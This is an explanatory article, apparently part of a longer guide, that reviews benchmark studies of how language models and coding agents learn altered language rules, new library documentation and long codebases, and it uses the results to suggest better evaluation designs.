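Supplying the K rules to GPT-5-mini lowered its score from 100 to 99. With the rules supplied, swapping the operators lowered the score from 99 to 79, and using new symbols instead lowered it to 94. For QwQ 32B, an open model from Alibaba, supplying the small-step rules raised the score from 93 to 98. Swapping the operators then lowered it by 91 points, and using new symbols instead lowered it by 12. For both models, the drop from swapping operators was far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 5.2 points.

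Thimmaiah and colleagues tested the effect of supplying the rules only on the standard language, which the models already know, so the effect is a poor measure of learning. GPT-5-mini solved every program without the rules, so its score could not improve. Comparing scores on the altered language with and without its rules would measure learning better.

The drop in score when the rules change can also mislead. GPT-4o-mini lost only 18 points in the swap, slightly fewer than GPT-5-mini, but it fell from 24% to 6%, while GPT-5-mini still solved 79% of the swapped programs. Evaluators should therefore report the scores as well as the differences.

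Perhaps most surprisingly, QwQ solved 71% of the swapped programs with K rules but only 7% with small-step rules, although the swapped operators had the same meanings in both. OpenAI's o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, solving 63% compared with 41% with K rules. So the way a rule is written can matter as much as what it means, and an evaluator who tries only one version of a manual may mistake a problem with that version for a failure to learn.

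Reasoning step by step did not help models use the new meanings instead of the familiar ones. With K rules, it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 26% to 78% on the standard language, but lowered it from 6% to 2%, or about three of the 162 programs, on the swapped one. A model that used only the familiar meanings would probably also get a few right, since some programs may give the same result either way.

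### Long programs and full derivations

Swapping operators barely lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on short programs but lowered it much more on long ones. The researchers used a program generator to write 165 programs with a median length of 794 lines and many nested loops and conditionals. Given K rules, Gemini solved 69% of these under standard meanings, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped operators. Given small-step rules instead, it solved 39% with swapped operators.

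A fall from 69% to 26% sounds as if Gemini stopped following the rules, but a small increase in slips could have the same effect. A typical run of these programs takes about 190 steps. If a model got each step right independently with the same probability, then

$$0.998^{190} \approx 0.68 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.993^{190} \approx 0.26.$$

By this rough calculation, Gemini's accuracy per step would have fallen from about 99.8% to 99.3%. Real steps are not independent, and many don't involve a swapped operator, so the error rate on the swapped ones must be higher than 0.7%. Still, a model can know a rule, apply it correctly nearly every time and fail most long programs. An evaluator should use short programs to test whether a model has learned a rule, and long ones to measure how reliably it applies the rule.

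In another PLSemanticsBench task, the model has to write out the whole derivation for the same short programs, listing every rule it applies, in order, and the values of the variables after each step. Only four of the 11 models got any derivations completely right. With small-step rules, Gemini gave the right final values for 99% of programs and the right derivation for 32%. GPT-5-mini scored 100% and 17%.

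In the swap, Gemini got 98% of the final values right and 35% of the derivations. Ordinary knowledge of C gives wrong values there, so Gemini must have taken the new meanings from the rules, even though it usually could not write out every step in the required form. With standard meanings, the models may well reach the right values through their ordinary knowledge of C, without using the rules.

Derivations are also scored strictly, so one misnumbered rule makes the whole answer wrong. In one example from a follow-up test in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a five-line program set a variable to zero and then divided by it to get a remainder. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified the error but got no credit because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. For a library evaluation, checking the result is therefore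 a better test of whether an agent knows a rule than asking it to recite the steps.

### Contradicting a habit and removing a cue

The swap and the new symbols test different things. A swap contradicts a habit, so a model that relies on what it knows gives a specific wrong answer. In the price-list library, this would mean keeping the name "merge" but making the operation keep the higher price. A new symbol, such as the name "florp" for the original operation, gives the model no habit to follow, so it has to look up the meaning or guess it.

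QwQ solved 86% of programs with new symbols under the small-step rules, so it could read and apply those rules. It solved only 7% when the meanings of familiar symbols were swapped. That failure is much more likely to come from habit than from an inability to learn the rules. If a model fails in both conditions, as GPT-4o-mini did, comparing them can't show whether the cause is habit or a general difficulty with the task.

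In the follow-up by Marinov and colleagues, the task is to predict whether a program will run and, if it won't, to name the rule it breaks. On short programs, the median drop was 19 points for the swap and 32 points for new symbols. This seems at first to contradict the pattern in PLSemanticsBench, where the swap was usually harder.

The difference probably comes from the task. The programs fall into six groups of equal size. One group is valid, and each of the others contains one kind of error: a "break" outside a loop, a "continue" outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, or an undeclared variable. The swap directly disguises only the division by zero, so a model that ignored the swap could still get about five of the six groups right, or 83%. Models that scored at least 96% with standard rules scored between 71% and 81% with the swap, no better than they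 could have done by ignoring it. The new symbols also replace words such as "break" and "continue", which a model needs in order to recognise two of the errors.

The smaller drop is therefore not evidence that the models applied the new meanings instead of the familiar ones. Before running a swap test, an evaluator should calculate the score a model would get by using the original meanings, and keep only the questions where those meanings give a wrong answer.

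New symbols can make programs longer, because a model's tokenizer may split an unusual letter into several tokens. In PLSemanticsBench, they roughly doubled the median length of the long programs, from 9,183 tokens to 19,016. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested whether this affected scores by giving GPT-4o-mini symbols that each took up one token. Its scores on the short programs did not improve, and with small-step rules they fell from 8.4% to 7.0%. This is weak evidence about stronger models, since GPT-4o-mini was already failing nearly everything.

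Marinov and colleagues provide better evidence, because all their new symbols were single tokens. On long programs with K rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the strongest models they tested, fell from 89% with standard symbols to 68% with new ones. On short programs, it scored 98% with the new symbols, almost the same as with standard ones. Extra tokens can't explain the drop on long programs, though looking up unfamiliar symbols hundreds of times may be hard for other reasons.

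A model can also guess what some new symbols mean without seeing the rules. If the last line of a loop changes the counter i, and an unfamiliar letter stands between i and 1, the letter probably means plus. A closed-book run, in which the model isn't given the rules, would show how well it does by guessing.

Both conditions also leave the underlying operations unchanged, so a model can translate the program back into ordinary C and trace its execution. Renamed copies of known libraries have the same weakness. To test whether a model can learn a new abstraction, the evaluator has to change the behaviour as well as the label. For instance, `merge` could keep the higher price unless an item is on sale in both lists, a rule that swapping familiar symbols cannot produce.

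### Names as cues for remembered answers

Removing names can also reveal memorisation. A program's behaviour doesn't depend on what its author called the variables, so consistent renaming should not change a model's prediction of the output. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested this on 37 complex examples from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, and 96 solutions to LiveCodeBench problems. They renamed everything in four ways:

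- Neutral names, such as "var1" and "method1".
- Strings of characters that look alike and are hard to tell apart.
- Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine.
- Misleading names, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers up.

Most scores fell when the names changed. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o predicted 82.9% of outputs correctly with the original names, 82.3% with misleading names, 75.5% with neutral names and 68.7% with the look-alike strings. Unlike in the PLSemanticsBench swap, the model can read the function's code, which contradicts the misleading name. The look-alike strings lowered LiveCodeBench scores the most for all four models, possibly because variables whose names differ by one character are hard to keep track of.

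To test directly for memorization, the researchers gave the programs new inputs that should produce new outputs, then counted how often a model answered with the output from the original dataset. With the original names, GPT-4o did this on 13 LiveCodeBench samples and Llama 4 Maverick on 9. Both counts fell to 5 with look-alike names, and to 2 and 3, respectively, with misleading names. The other two models never did this on LiveCodeBench.

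These numbers are small but hard to explain without memory. The researchers had removed programs with only a few possible outputs, so a model was unlikely to give the old answer by chance. The names seem to have prompted models to recall old outputs, and renaming weakened this effect. Recall accounts for only part of the lost accuracy, since some models lost points without ever giving an old answer.

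The same method would improve a swap test, because a wrong answer can reveal a habit, as it did with the price lists. If plus means minus and the program computes 10 + 3, the correct answer is 7. An answer of 13 suggests that the model used the usual meaning of plus, while 6 suggests an arithmetic slip. The evaluator can work out the habitual answer to every question in advance and count how often the model gives it.

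A model can also carry misleading names into the code it writes. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when reconstructing disguised code. Similarly, an agent using an altered library might apply a changed merge rule correctly and still describe the old one in a comment, so its comments are poor evidence of what it understood.

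### Resisting a habit is a separate skill

To pass a swap test, a model must learn the new meaning from the material and keep using it despite its familiarity with the old one. A model can therefore learn the new meaning and still fail the test by reverting to the old one.

People also have this problem. In the Stroop effect, people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour, even though they know both colours. A programmer who has to read plus as minus for an afternoon will be slow and make mistakes even if they understand the rule.

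Misleading names in ordinary code seem to hurt people's comprehension only a little. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), people predicted what programs would output. Neutral renaming lowered their accuracy by 1.78% and misleading names by 2.44%, while scrambling the order of execution lowered it by 6.31%. But every operator in these programs kept its normal meaning. A fair human comparison for PLSemanticsBench would give programmers the same swapped rules as the models and enough time to use them.

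The text after a definition can also affect whether a model keeps to the new meaning. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". Across 870 word pairs, the average probability of the redefined word rose from 0% to 59%, so the model did apply the instruction.

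Then the researchers put one extra sentence between the instruction and the question. If that sentence used "mouse" in its normal sense, as in "The mouse eats crumbs", the model went back to preferring "mouse". Without the redefinition, the same sentence had almost no effect. The experiment covers a single, fairly small model and measures only the next word, but it suggests a practical danger for library tests. Suppose the evaluator changes the merge rule in the manual but forgets an old example further down. A model that reverts to the old rule may be responding to that example rather than to its training. The evaluator should therefore run every example in the altered manual against the altered library before the test.

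All the PLSemanticsBench scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The 2026 follow-up tested only open models, and there seem to be no published swap results for this year's frontier models. Since Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 97% and 98% on the short swapped programs, newer frontier models would probably score high on them too. The long programs are more likely to show differences between these models, but scores on them depend on both knowing the rule and applying it correctly over many steps. Changing several rules in ways that swapping symbols back can't undo would make a short test harder.

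An agent with a shell can also avoid much of the conflict by writing a small interpreter for the altered language and running the program through it, so that it never has to read plus as minus itself. This is a legitimate way to pass, because the agent has to understand the rules to write the interpreter. But scores from models working without tools may overstate how much a swap would hurt such an agent.

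## Varying what the model is told about the library

Swap tests change what familiar material means. An evaluator can also keep the library and the task fixed and change only what the model is told about them. For the price-list library, one run might supply only the task, while other runs each add one thing: the name "merge", the rule in plain English, or an example call. Differences between the scores show how much each piece of information helps the model.

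*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) used this design with functions from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Models got a short description of a function, a list of its arguments, both, or the full documentation. NovelAPIBench breaks the information down further and adds examples and source code as separate conditions.

### Twelve versions of the same test

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using its 1,670 tasks, which involve 856 functions, methods and classes. For each of these they prepared a bundle of information. The bundle for the audio filter, for example, has these parts:

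- The function's full name.
- Its signature, which lists the three inputs (a cutoff frequency, a transition width and a filter length) and explains each.
- Three examples of code that uses it.
- A 330-word description of how it works.
- Its source code, 21 lines long.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of these parts and reported pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves in a single attempt. A program passes if it runs without an error, calls the function under test, and makes calls that match those in a reference solution. The second column of scores comes from tests in which a search program picks the documentation.

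| Information | Supplied directly | Found by search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Name | 20.4% | 8.1% |
| Name and signature | 43.0% | 25.6% |
| Description | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% | 26.1% |
| Examples | 67.2% | 44.8% |
| Name, signature and examples | 69.5% | 49.4% |
| Everything | 71.4% | 51.0% |

Because of the novelty filter, the score was close to zero when the model was told nothing about the library. Examples helped more than any other single item, and adding all the other information raised the score by only about four more points.

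The parts overlap, so the table doesn't show the value of each one in isolation. Source code begins with a line that contains the function's name and inputs, and an example contains the name and at least some of the inputs. But the description on its own came without the name and signature, and only 14% of the resulting programs contained a call to the right function.

But the description added little even when the model also had the name and signature. On tasks shared by three sizes of Qwen model, it raised the score by 3.3 points for the smallest model and 0.3 for the largest. This makes it harder to measure whether a model has learned an abstraction, because a manual would normally explain the rules in the description. The description probably added little because most of these tasks test whether the model can write the right call. The scoring also doesn't compare the program's final output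 with the correct one. If a task depended on what merge does with an item that appears in only one list, a description of the rule would probably matter much more.

Signatures helped most when an existing function had changed. Adding the name and signature to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4% for changed functions, and from 68.5% to 69.1% for new ones. An example can easily leave out the input that changed, while a signature lists every input.

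Five other open models also scored higher with examples than with signatures. With the full bundle, their scores ranged from 39.7% for a 7B reasoning model to 84.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Tasks that required more code were harder even with the full bundle. The main model solved 86.0% of the easy tasks, where the missing code is typically three lines long, but only 44.4% of the hard ones, where it is typically 15.

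### Six types of failure

Liu and colleagues sorted each failed program into one of six types:

- **Wrong function.** The program calls a different function, invents one, or does the job with its own code.
- **Wrong import.** It names the right function but looks for it in the wrong part of the library.
- **Invalid Python.** Python can't read the program at all.
- **Wrong arguments.** The function rejects its inputs. One program gave a SciPy image filter an "axis" option that the filter does not have.
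- **Wrong data shape or type.** The inputs have the right names but the wrong structure, such as a table with missing columns.
- **Wrong logic.** The call is acceptable, but the code around it is not. In one case a function correctly returned a set of column names, and the program then used the set to select columns from a Pandas table, which Pandas doesn't allow.

Supplying the name reduced wrong-function failures from 83.1% of tasks to 41.9%. Adding the signature then reduced wrong arguments from 19.4% of tasks to 6.6%. Examples helped with both problems. With examples, 88.2% of programs contained a call to the right function, and 76.2% of those programs passed. With the name and signature, the figures were 72.9% and 58.9%.

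The failure types suggest different remedies. A model that picks the wrong function may need a better index, while one that fails on logic may know the library well enough but have written a bad program. Simple rules assigned some of the failure labels and GPT-5-mini assigned the rest. These labels matched human ones only about 84% of the time.

### Complete specifications and a missing conversion

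A second study, *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller gains from documentation. It tested models on two libraries first released in June 2024, ndonnx, which handles arrays (grids of numbers) for machine-learning models, and numba-cuda, which runs Python code on Nvidia's graphics chips. Programmers wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx (NdonnxEval) and 187 for numba-cuda (NumbaEval). The study also introduces PriCoder, a method of training models on a particular library.

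In the main comparison, the model gets either no documentation or oracle documentation, which gives the signature and description of each function the task requires and no others. On NumbaEval, oracle documentation raised Llama 3.1 8B's score only from 8.13% to 13.10%. Larger models scored higher but did not gain much more. Llama 3.1 70B went from 35.88% to 44.22%, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, went from 29.95% to 39.04%.

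One failure from NdonnxEval shows how a model can have the right information and still not use it. The task was to multiply every number in an array by a given amount, and the model was DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It received two specifications:

- `asarray` converts ordinary data, such as a list of numbers, into the library's own Array type.
- `multiply` multiplies two inputs, at least one of which must already be an Array.

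A correct program calls `asarray` on the data and then passes the result to `multiply`. The model wrote a single line that called `multiply` on the raw data. Neither input was an Array, so the program stopped with an error that repeated the requirement from the specification.

The model may have failed to connect two facts, since one specification states the requirement and the other describes the function that satisfies it. A more charitable explanation is that the model assumed the conversion had already happened, because the program's first line labels the data as an `Array`.

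Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, describe the same mistake with a function that compares numbers. The model that received a note from earlier failed attempts, instructing it to convert raw inputs with `asarray` first, wrote a correct program. The specification in the multiplication example only stated a condition, not the step needed to meet it. Documentation can therefore contain all the information needed for a task and still leave the model to work out a step.

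### Why the two studies differ

The two studies gave models different information. Specifications contain no examples, so the fair comparison is with the NovelAPIBench run that supplied names, signatures and descriptions (46.9%), not the run that supplied everything (71.4%). Both studies tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. With specifications, its score rose from 23.4% to 52.6% on NdonnxEval, but only from 16.0% to 25.0% on NumbaEval.

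The tasks also differ in how many functions they need. NovelAPIBench tests one function at a time, while the average task needs 4.6 library functions in NdonnxEval and 6.7 in NumbaEval. If a model used each function correctly 70% of the time, independently, it would get all seven functions in a seven-function task right about 8% of the time.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of three small models, specifications reduced calls to nonexistent functions on NdonnxEval from 26.3% of library calls to 1.6%. But the programs still called only 47% of the required functions on NdonnxEval and 53% on NumbaEval, although the models were told in the prompt that the specified functions were all the ones the task required.

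The starting scores differ too. NovelAPIBench fails any program that bypasses the function under test. The other study accepts any program that passes the tests, and Zhang and colleagues note that models solved some tasks without documentation by writing standalone code. When asked for the signatures of the libraries' functions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B recalled 0.2% for ndonnx and 7.3% for numba-cuda. It evidently solved many of its closed-book tasks without knowing the library well. More than 90% of the closed-book programs did call the library somewhere, so the successful ones may often combine a few lucky guesses about the library with ordinary code.

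A small gain from documentation may mean that the model had other ways to pass, not that it failed to learn from what it read. NumbaEval seems especially open to this problem. Li and colleagues found that documentation raised the share of tasks Qwen3-32B solved from 52.9% to 53.5% on NumbaEval, and from 24.3% to 51.5% on NdonnxEval. They point out that many NumbaEval tasks and their starter code contain strong hints about GPU programming, which the model can already do.

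Small differences between such gains deserve little weight. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on NumbaEval and measured a gain of 1.3 points, while Zhang and colleagues had measured 8.9. The two teams used different settings, including for the randomness of the model's answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding source code to the specifications, and replacing the specifications with four worked examples from similar tasks.

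| Model | Tasks | No documentation | Specifications | Specifications and source code | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | NdonnxEval | 23.4% | 52.6% | 53.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | NumbaEval | 16.0% | 25.0% | 5.1% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NdonnxEval | 15.9% | 30.4% | 29.8% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NumbaEval | 8.1% | 13.1% | 5.1% | 17.2% |

Examples worked better than specifications on NumbaEval but worse on NdonnxEval, so they are not always the best form of documentation. These examples were also weaker than the ones in NovelAPIBench. The model being tested wrote the NumbaEval and NdonnxEval examples, and a search program chose them by similarity to the task, so they did not necessarily use the right functions.

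NumbaEval scores were lower with source code than with no documentation. In NovelAPIBench, adding source code to the name and signature had raised the score from 43.0% to 58.1%. Length may explain the difference. The typical source code in NovelAPIBench was 26 lines long, and Liu and colleagues excluded anything over 12,000 characters. Evaluators who compare types of information should therefore also report the length of each.

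### Learning from an example or copying it

An example can raise a model's score even if the model doesn't learn the rule behind it. Suppose the manual for a price-list library has only one example of `merge`, and in that example the later price is also the lower one. A model can copy the call, put in new lists and pass the test without knowing whether `merge` keeps the later price or the lower one.

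In NovelAPIBench, the examples had an unfair advantage because the language model that wrote the tasks had seen them. Liu and colleagues checked this by generating fresh examples that had played no part in writing or filtering the tasks. On the 1,617 tasks for which this worked, the score with examples alone fell from 67.8% to 61.0%, still far above the 44.5% with names and signatures.

About seven points of the examples' 23-point lead over names and signatures depended on the original set of examples. For functions that had changed, the original examples led, but fresh ones scored 8.0 points below names and signatures. Most of the overall benefit therefore did not come from one lucky set. This doesn't rule out copying, because a fresh example still shows how to write the call. The same language model also wrote both sets from the same documentation.

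A more direct test is to give the model an example that doesn't fit the task. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four less common Python libraries. In most runs, the documentation contained the line of code that the model had to write, so the model could easily pass by copying it. Removing the examples from the right page of documentation lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's scores from 79–90% to 56–84%, depending on the library.

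The researchers then took 133 functions from the Ivy library and supplied an example that differed from the task. This time, four of the five models did better without the example. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rose from 69.2% to 79.7%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 66.2% to 78.2%. The larger Qwen model improved by one task. A reasoning model based on Qwen 32B did worse by two tasks without the example. When it had the example, it adapted it to the task in its reasoning.

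In one task, the 32B Qwen model copied part of the only example in the documentation. The correct call to a signal-processing function used a step of 2 and the option "SAME", while the example used a step of 1 and "VALID". The model changed the step to 2 but kept "VALID". After the researchers added four more examples, two with each option, it wrote the correct call.

This experiment probably understates how useful examples are for a truly new library. Ivy's functions closely resemble those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, two popular machine-learning libraries, so a model can often guess how to use them without an example. But the results show that Chen and colleagues' high scores with matching examples are weak evidence of learning. To detect copying, an evaluator can choose tasks where copying the example gives a specific wrong answer, as in a swap test.

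### When a search program picks the documentation

Real users have to find the right page of documentation, a step that oracle documentation removes. Liu and colleagues reran their tasks with a search program that picked five passages from the documentation of related libraries. Scores fell by 17 to 24 points across the five main combinations of information, and from 71.4% to 51.0% with the full bundle.

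Failed searches account for about 13 of the 20 points lost. The search missed the right function on 378 of the 1,670 tasks, and the model solved 1.9% of those, compared with 60.1% when it got the full bundle directly. The other seven points were lost on tasks where the search found at least one passage about the right function.

To compare the kinds of information fairly, the researchers also looked at 960 tasks where the search succeeded under all four combinations. The loss on these tasks was 6.4 points with the full bundle and 3.9 with names and signatures. A successful search could still return only part of the documentation, because the program cut long documents into passages of up to 512 words. Passages about other functions may also have distracted the model.

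Zhang and colleagues found good evidence that irrelevant documentation can distract a model. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B ordinary Python problems that needed no special library, along with search results from the numba-cuda documentation, and its score fell from 85.4% to 59.0%. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to check whether a dictionary's keys were all lower case or all upper case, and it wrote a program for a graphics chip.

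A low score with search can come from a bad search, incomplete passages or distraction, as well as from a failure to learn. Running the same tasks with oracle documentation separates the search problems from the other causes.

### Training on other functions

Further training, called fine-tuning, can make a model better at using documentation without teaching it the library under test. Liu and colleagues trained the main model on tasks for one set of functions and tested it on 348 tasks for 178 other functions. They trained it either on tasks and solutions alone or with a method called RAFT, which usually added documentation for the right function and two irrelevant ones.

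| Training | Score without documentation | Score with the full bundle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Tasks and solutions | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |

The trained models still had almost no knowledge of the new functions, but they used the documentation better. Part of the improvement may come from learning what the test rewards. Before training, the model wrote its own version of the function on 24 of the 348 tasks, even when given the documentation. After training with either method, it did so only once. But RAFT also fixed 24 of the 37 failures caused by faulty logic, so the model must have learned more than to call the function it was shown.

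Training on the target functions themselves mostly led the model to memorize solutions. After longer training, it solved 97.4% of its training tasks without documentation, but only 19.5% of new tasks that used the same functions. PriCoder did better by generating thousands of varied practice tasks for a library and keeping those that passed automatic checks. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on NumbaEval without documentation from 8.1% to 23.6%. Practice on the other library did not help, which suggests that the model had learned something about numba-cuda and not just the format of the tasks.

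If one model scores higher than another when both have documentation, its developer may have trained it on the library or trained it to use documentation in general. A closed-book run can help distinguish these explanations, because only training on the library should raise the score without documentation.

### Evidence from stronger agents

Nearly all of these results come from small or older models. The largest model in NovelAPIBench has 32 billion parameters and dates from 2024, the same year as DeepSeek-V3. The models also wrote their code in one pass, without opening files or running anything. Today's frontier agents would very likely score much higher, and they may benefit from different information. Adding examples to the name and signature raised scores by 24 to 28 points for all three sizes of Qwen model. The benefit therefore did not fade between 7 and 32 billion parameters, but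 that is a narrow range.

The closest experiment on a stronger agent removed tools instead of types of information. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tested an agent built on Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, in programming languages it did not know well. Removing the tools for browsing the documentation's table of contents and sections lowered its score the least, while removing the tools for running and submitting code lowered it much more. Without the browsing tools, the agent could still search the documentation in other ways, so the result doesn't show that it could manage without the documentation.

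*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) changed what an agent read, using a small model called Flash-lite. One task involved a "deny-override" rule, under which a single refusal outweighs any number of permissions. The existing code instead gave results that depended on the order of the entries. A tool called OpenWiki generated documentation that accurately described this behaviour, but the agent did no better with it than with no documentation. The agent needed to know what the code was supposed to do, which nobody could have learned by reading the code.

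To repeat the NovelAPIBench experiment on a frontier agent, the evaluator would have to hide the library's source code and built-in help, as in a closed-book run. Otherwise, an agent in the "name only" condition could look up most of the information the prompt withholds. The agent could also learn some of the library's behaviour by writing and running its own examples, so runs that allow this would need to be scored separately from runs that don't.

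## Finding and using library code in a large codebase

Libraries often sit inside codebases with thousands of files, and some of a library's rules appear only in the code. Suppose the price-list library is part of a shop's software. The merge function is in one file, and a setting in another file makes it ignore expired prices. To merge two lists correctly, an agent has to find both files, remember both rules while it reads other code, and work out how they combine.

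A single score on a large codebase mixes these three abilities. An agent that fails may never have opened the settings file, may have forgotten the rule twenty steps later, or may have misread it. Difficulty with finding alone can lower the score. NovelAPIBench's main model scored 20 points lower when a search program had to pick its documentation.

### How accuracy changes with length

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on inputs of 32,000 to a million tokens. In each bug-fixing task, the model receives a bug report, the files that the real fix changed, and enough random files from the same project to reach a set length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 29% of the bugs at 32,000 tokens but only 3% at 256,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed between 22% and 25% at lengths up to 256,000 tokens, and 7% at a million.

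Each length had its own set of 100 bugs, so some of the change could come from harder bugs. But Gemini's steady scores suggest that the bugs were about equally hard up to 256,000 tokens, so length is the more likely cause of Claude's drop. Newer models overtook both long ago.

Context length seemed to matter much less on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions about codebases. GPT-4.1 scored 72.6% at 32,000 tokens and 80.0% at a million. But multiple-choice scores can hide weaknesses. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) removed the four options from a subset of these questions and had another model grade the answers. At 32,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 80.5% to 42.5%. Guessing at random among the options when it didn't know the answer would have raised its score only to about 57%, so the rest of the gap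 must come from clues in the options or from stricter grading.

In a cleaner test, the same researchers wrote 114 questions about Java projects and asked all of them at each of six context lengths. When given answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.1% at both 32,000 and a million tokens. Without options, it scored 64.0% at the shorter length and 53.5% at the longer, with a peak of 73.7% in between.

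The steepest drops come from agents doing office and data work rather than programming. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the instructions for 15 tasks fixed while enlarging the emails, spreadsheets and databases that the agent had to search. As the material grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 96.0% to 14.7% and GPT-5.2's from 72.0% to 21.3%. Past 96,000 tokens, most agents stopped increasing how much they explored, so they read a shrinking share of the material.

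But more material can also mean more work. For example, one task is to list every final exam, and an agent with more courses may have more exams to list. A library test should add code that doesn't change the task.

### Copying code and understanding it

A model can find code in a long input without knowing what the code does. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities on the same code in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They placed a short Python function at 11 different positions among 20 to 80 unrelated functions, in inputs of up to about 16,000 tokens. The six larger models copied the function correctly more than 95% of the time, wherever it was.

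Models found it much harder to predict a function's output when the function was far from the start and end of the prompt. At the worst position, the median model's accuracy was 53% below its own best. The researchers then built a test, SemTrace, from functions that follow no familiar pattern. One function takes a number and returns four results by subtracting 43, adding 88, subtracting 65 and subtracting 74. On SemTrace, the median drop was 93%.

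Familiar patterns probably explain the difference, because a model that recognises a sorting function can predict its output without reading every line. To check this, the researchers deleted lines from the ordinary functions and asked for the original output anyway. If $R$ is a model's accuracy on the complete code and $R_i$ its accuracy on the $i$-th of $n$ incomplete versions, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R-R_i}{R}.$$

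A sensitivity near 1 means the model's answers depend on the code it was shown, while a value near 0 means it can answer without much of that code. When the researchers ran the incomplete functions in Python, removing a single line lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. The models, by contrast, kept about 40% of their original accuracy with half the lines removed. An evaluator could run the same test on the price-list library by deleting the line that picks the lower price. If an agent still predicts the lower price, it is relying on something other than that line.

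GPT-4.1 solved the SemTrace functions almost perfectly at every position in the input, but with four-digit numbers its accuracy fell by up to 31 points in the middle. The researchers think it had memorised the answers to small sums. Longer sums may also be easier to get wrong in a long input. The tests used older models and short inputs, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current models.

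A model can do worse when the relevant code is at the start of its input than when it is in the middle. Maharaj and colleagues tested the start, middle and end positions with inputs in COBOL, an old business programming language. At 64,000 tokens, IBM's small Granite model answered 16% of the open questions correctly when the code was at the start, 36% when it was in the middle and 62% when it was at the end. An evaluator therefore has to put the library in several positions and report each result.

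They also inserted an irrelevant snippet and described models as vulnerable to it, but it mostly had little effect in their results. On the Java questions at 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B scored 76% without the snippet and 76% to 78% with it. One unrelated snippet changes very little in an input already full of other code. Neither study tested similar code, which seems much more likely to confuse a model.

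### Relevant code that agents read and then drop

*ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures what an agent reads as well as whether its fix works. It contains 1,136 tasks from 66 open-source projects in eight programming languages. For each task, expert developers started from the real fix and traced the code that a programmer would need in order to write it. As a check, GPT-5 was given only this code and five attempts to write a fix that passed the tests. Another developer then removed anything unnecessary. The resulting "gold context" averages four files, 20 blocks (mostly functions and classes) and 460 lines.

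Just before submitting a fix, the agent has to list the code it considers essential. If $G$ is the gold context and $A$ is the agent's list,

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap G|}{|A|}.$$

The researchers calculate both for files, blocks and lines, and combine them into an average called F1. They also log everything the agent opens. If $S$ is all the code it has seen, the share of relevant code that it saw but left off its list is

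$$\text{drop}=1-\frac{|A\cap G|}{|S\cap G|}.$$

Suppose 40 lines of the price-list library matter for a task. An agent opens 30 of them but includes only 15 in the 60 lines it lists as essential, so it drops half of the relevant lines it saw. Its recall is 15/40, or 38%, and its precision is 15/60, or 25%.

The table shows four models in the same simple harness.

| Model | Line recall | Line precision | Relevant code dropped | Tasks solved |
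|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 19.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 36.4% |

The researchers conclude that agents often inspect the right code and then fail to use it. The two models that dropped the most code solved the fewest tasks, but four models are too few to show that one caused the other. The measure also depends on the agent's own list, and an agent can use a function in its fix but forget to list it. The drop is therefore better evidence of what an agent considered important than of what it used. All four models date from 2025.

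More elaborate harnesses were no more accurate at choosing which code to read. With GPT-5, the simple harness had the highest F1 for files, at 0.63, while four others scored between 0.39 and 0.54. Three of those four still solved slightly more tasks than the simple harness, so solving tasks depends on more than reading the right files.

One failure closely resembles misusing a library. An agent was fixing Requests, a popular Python library for contacting websites, and needed to use one of its internal classes. It read two of the class's methods but not the code that creates a new object, then passed that code a type of data it could not accept. The fix broke 26 tests. The agent had opened the right file, so a score based on which files an agent opens would have counted this as a success at finding the code.

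### Clues in the task description

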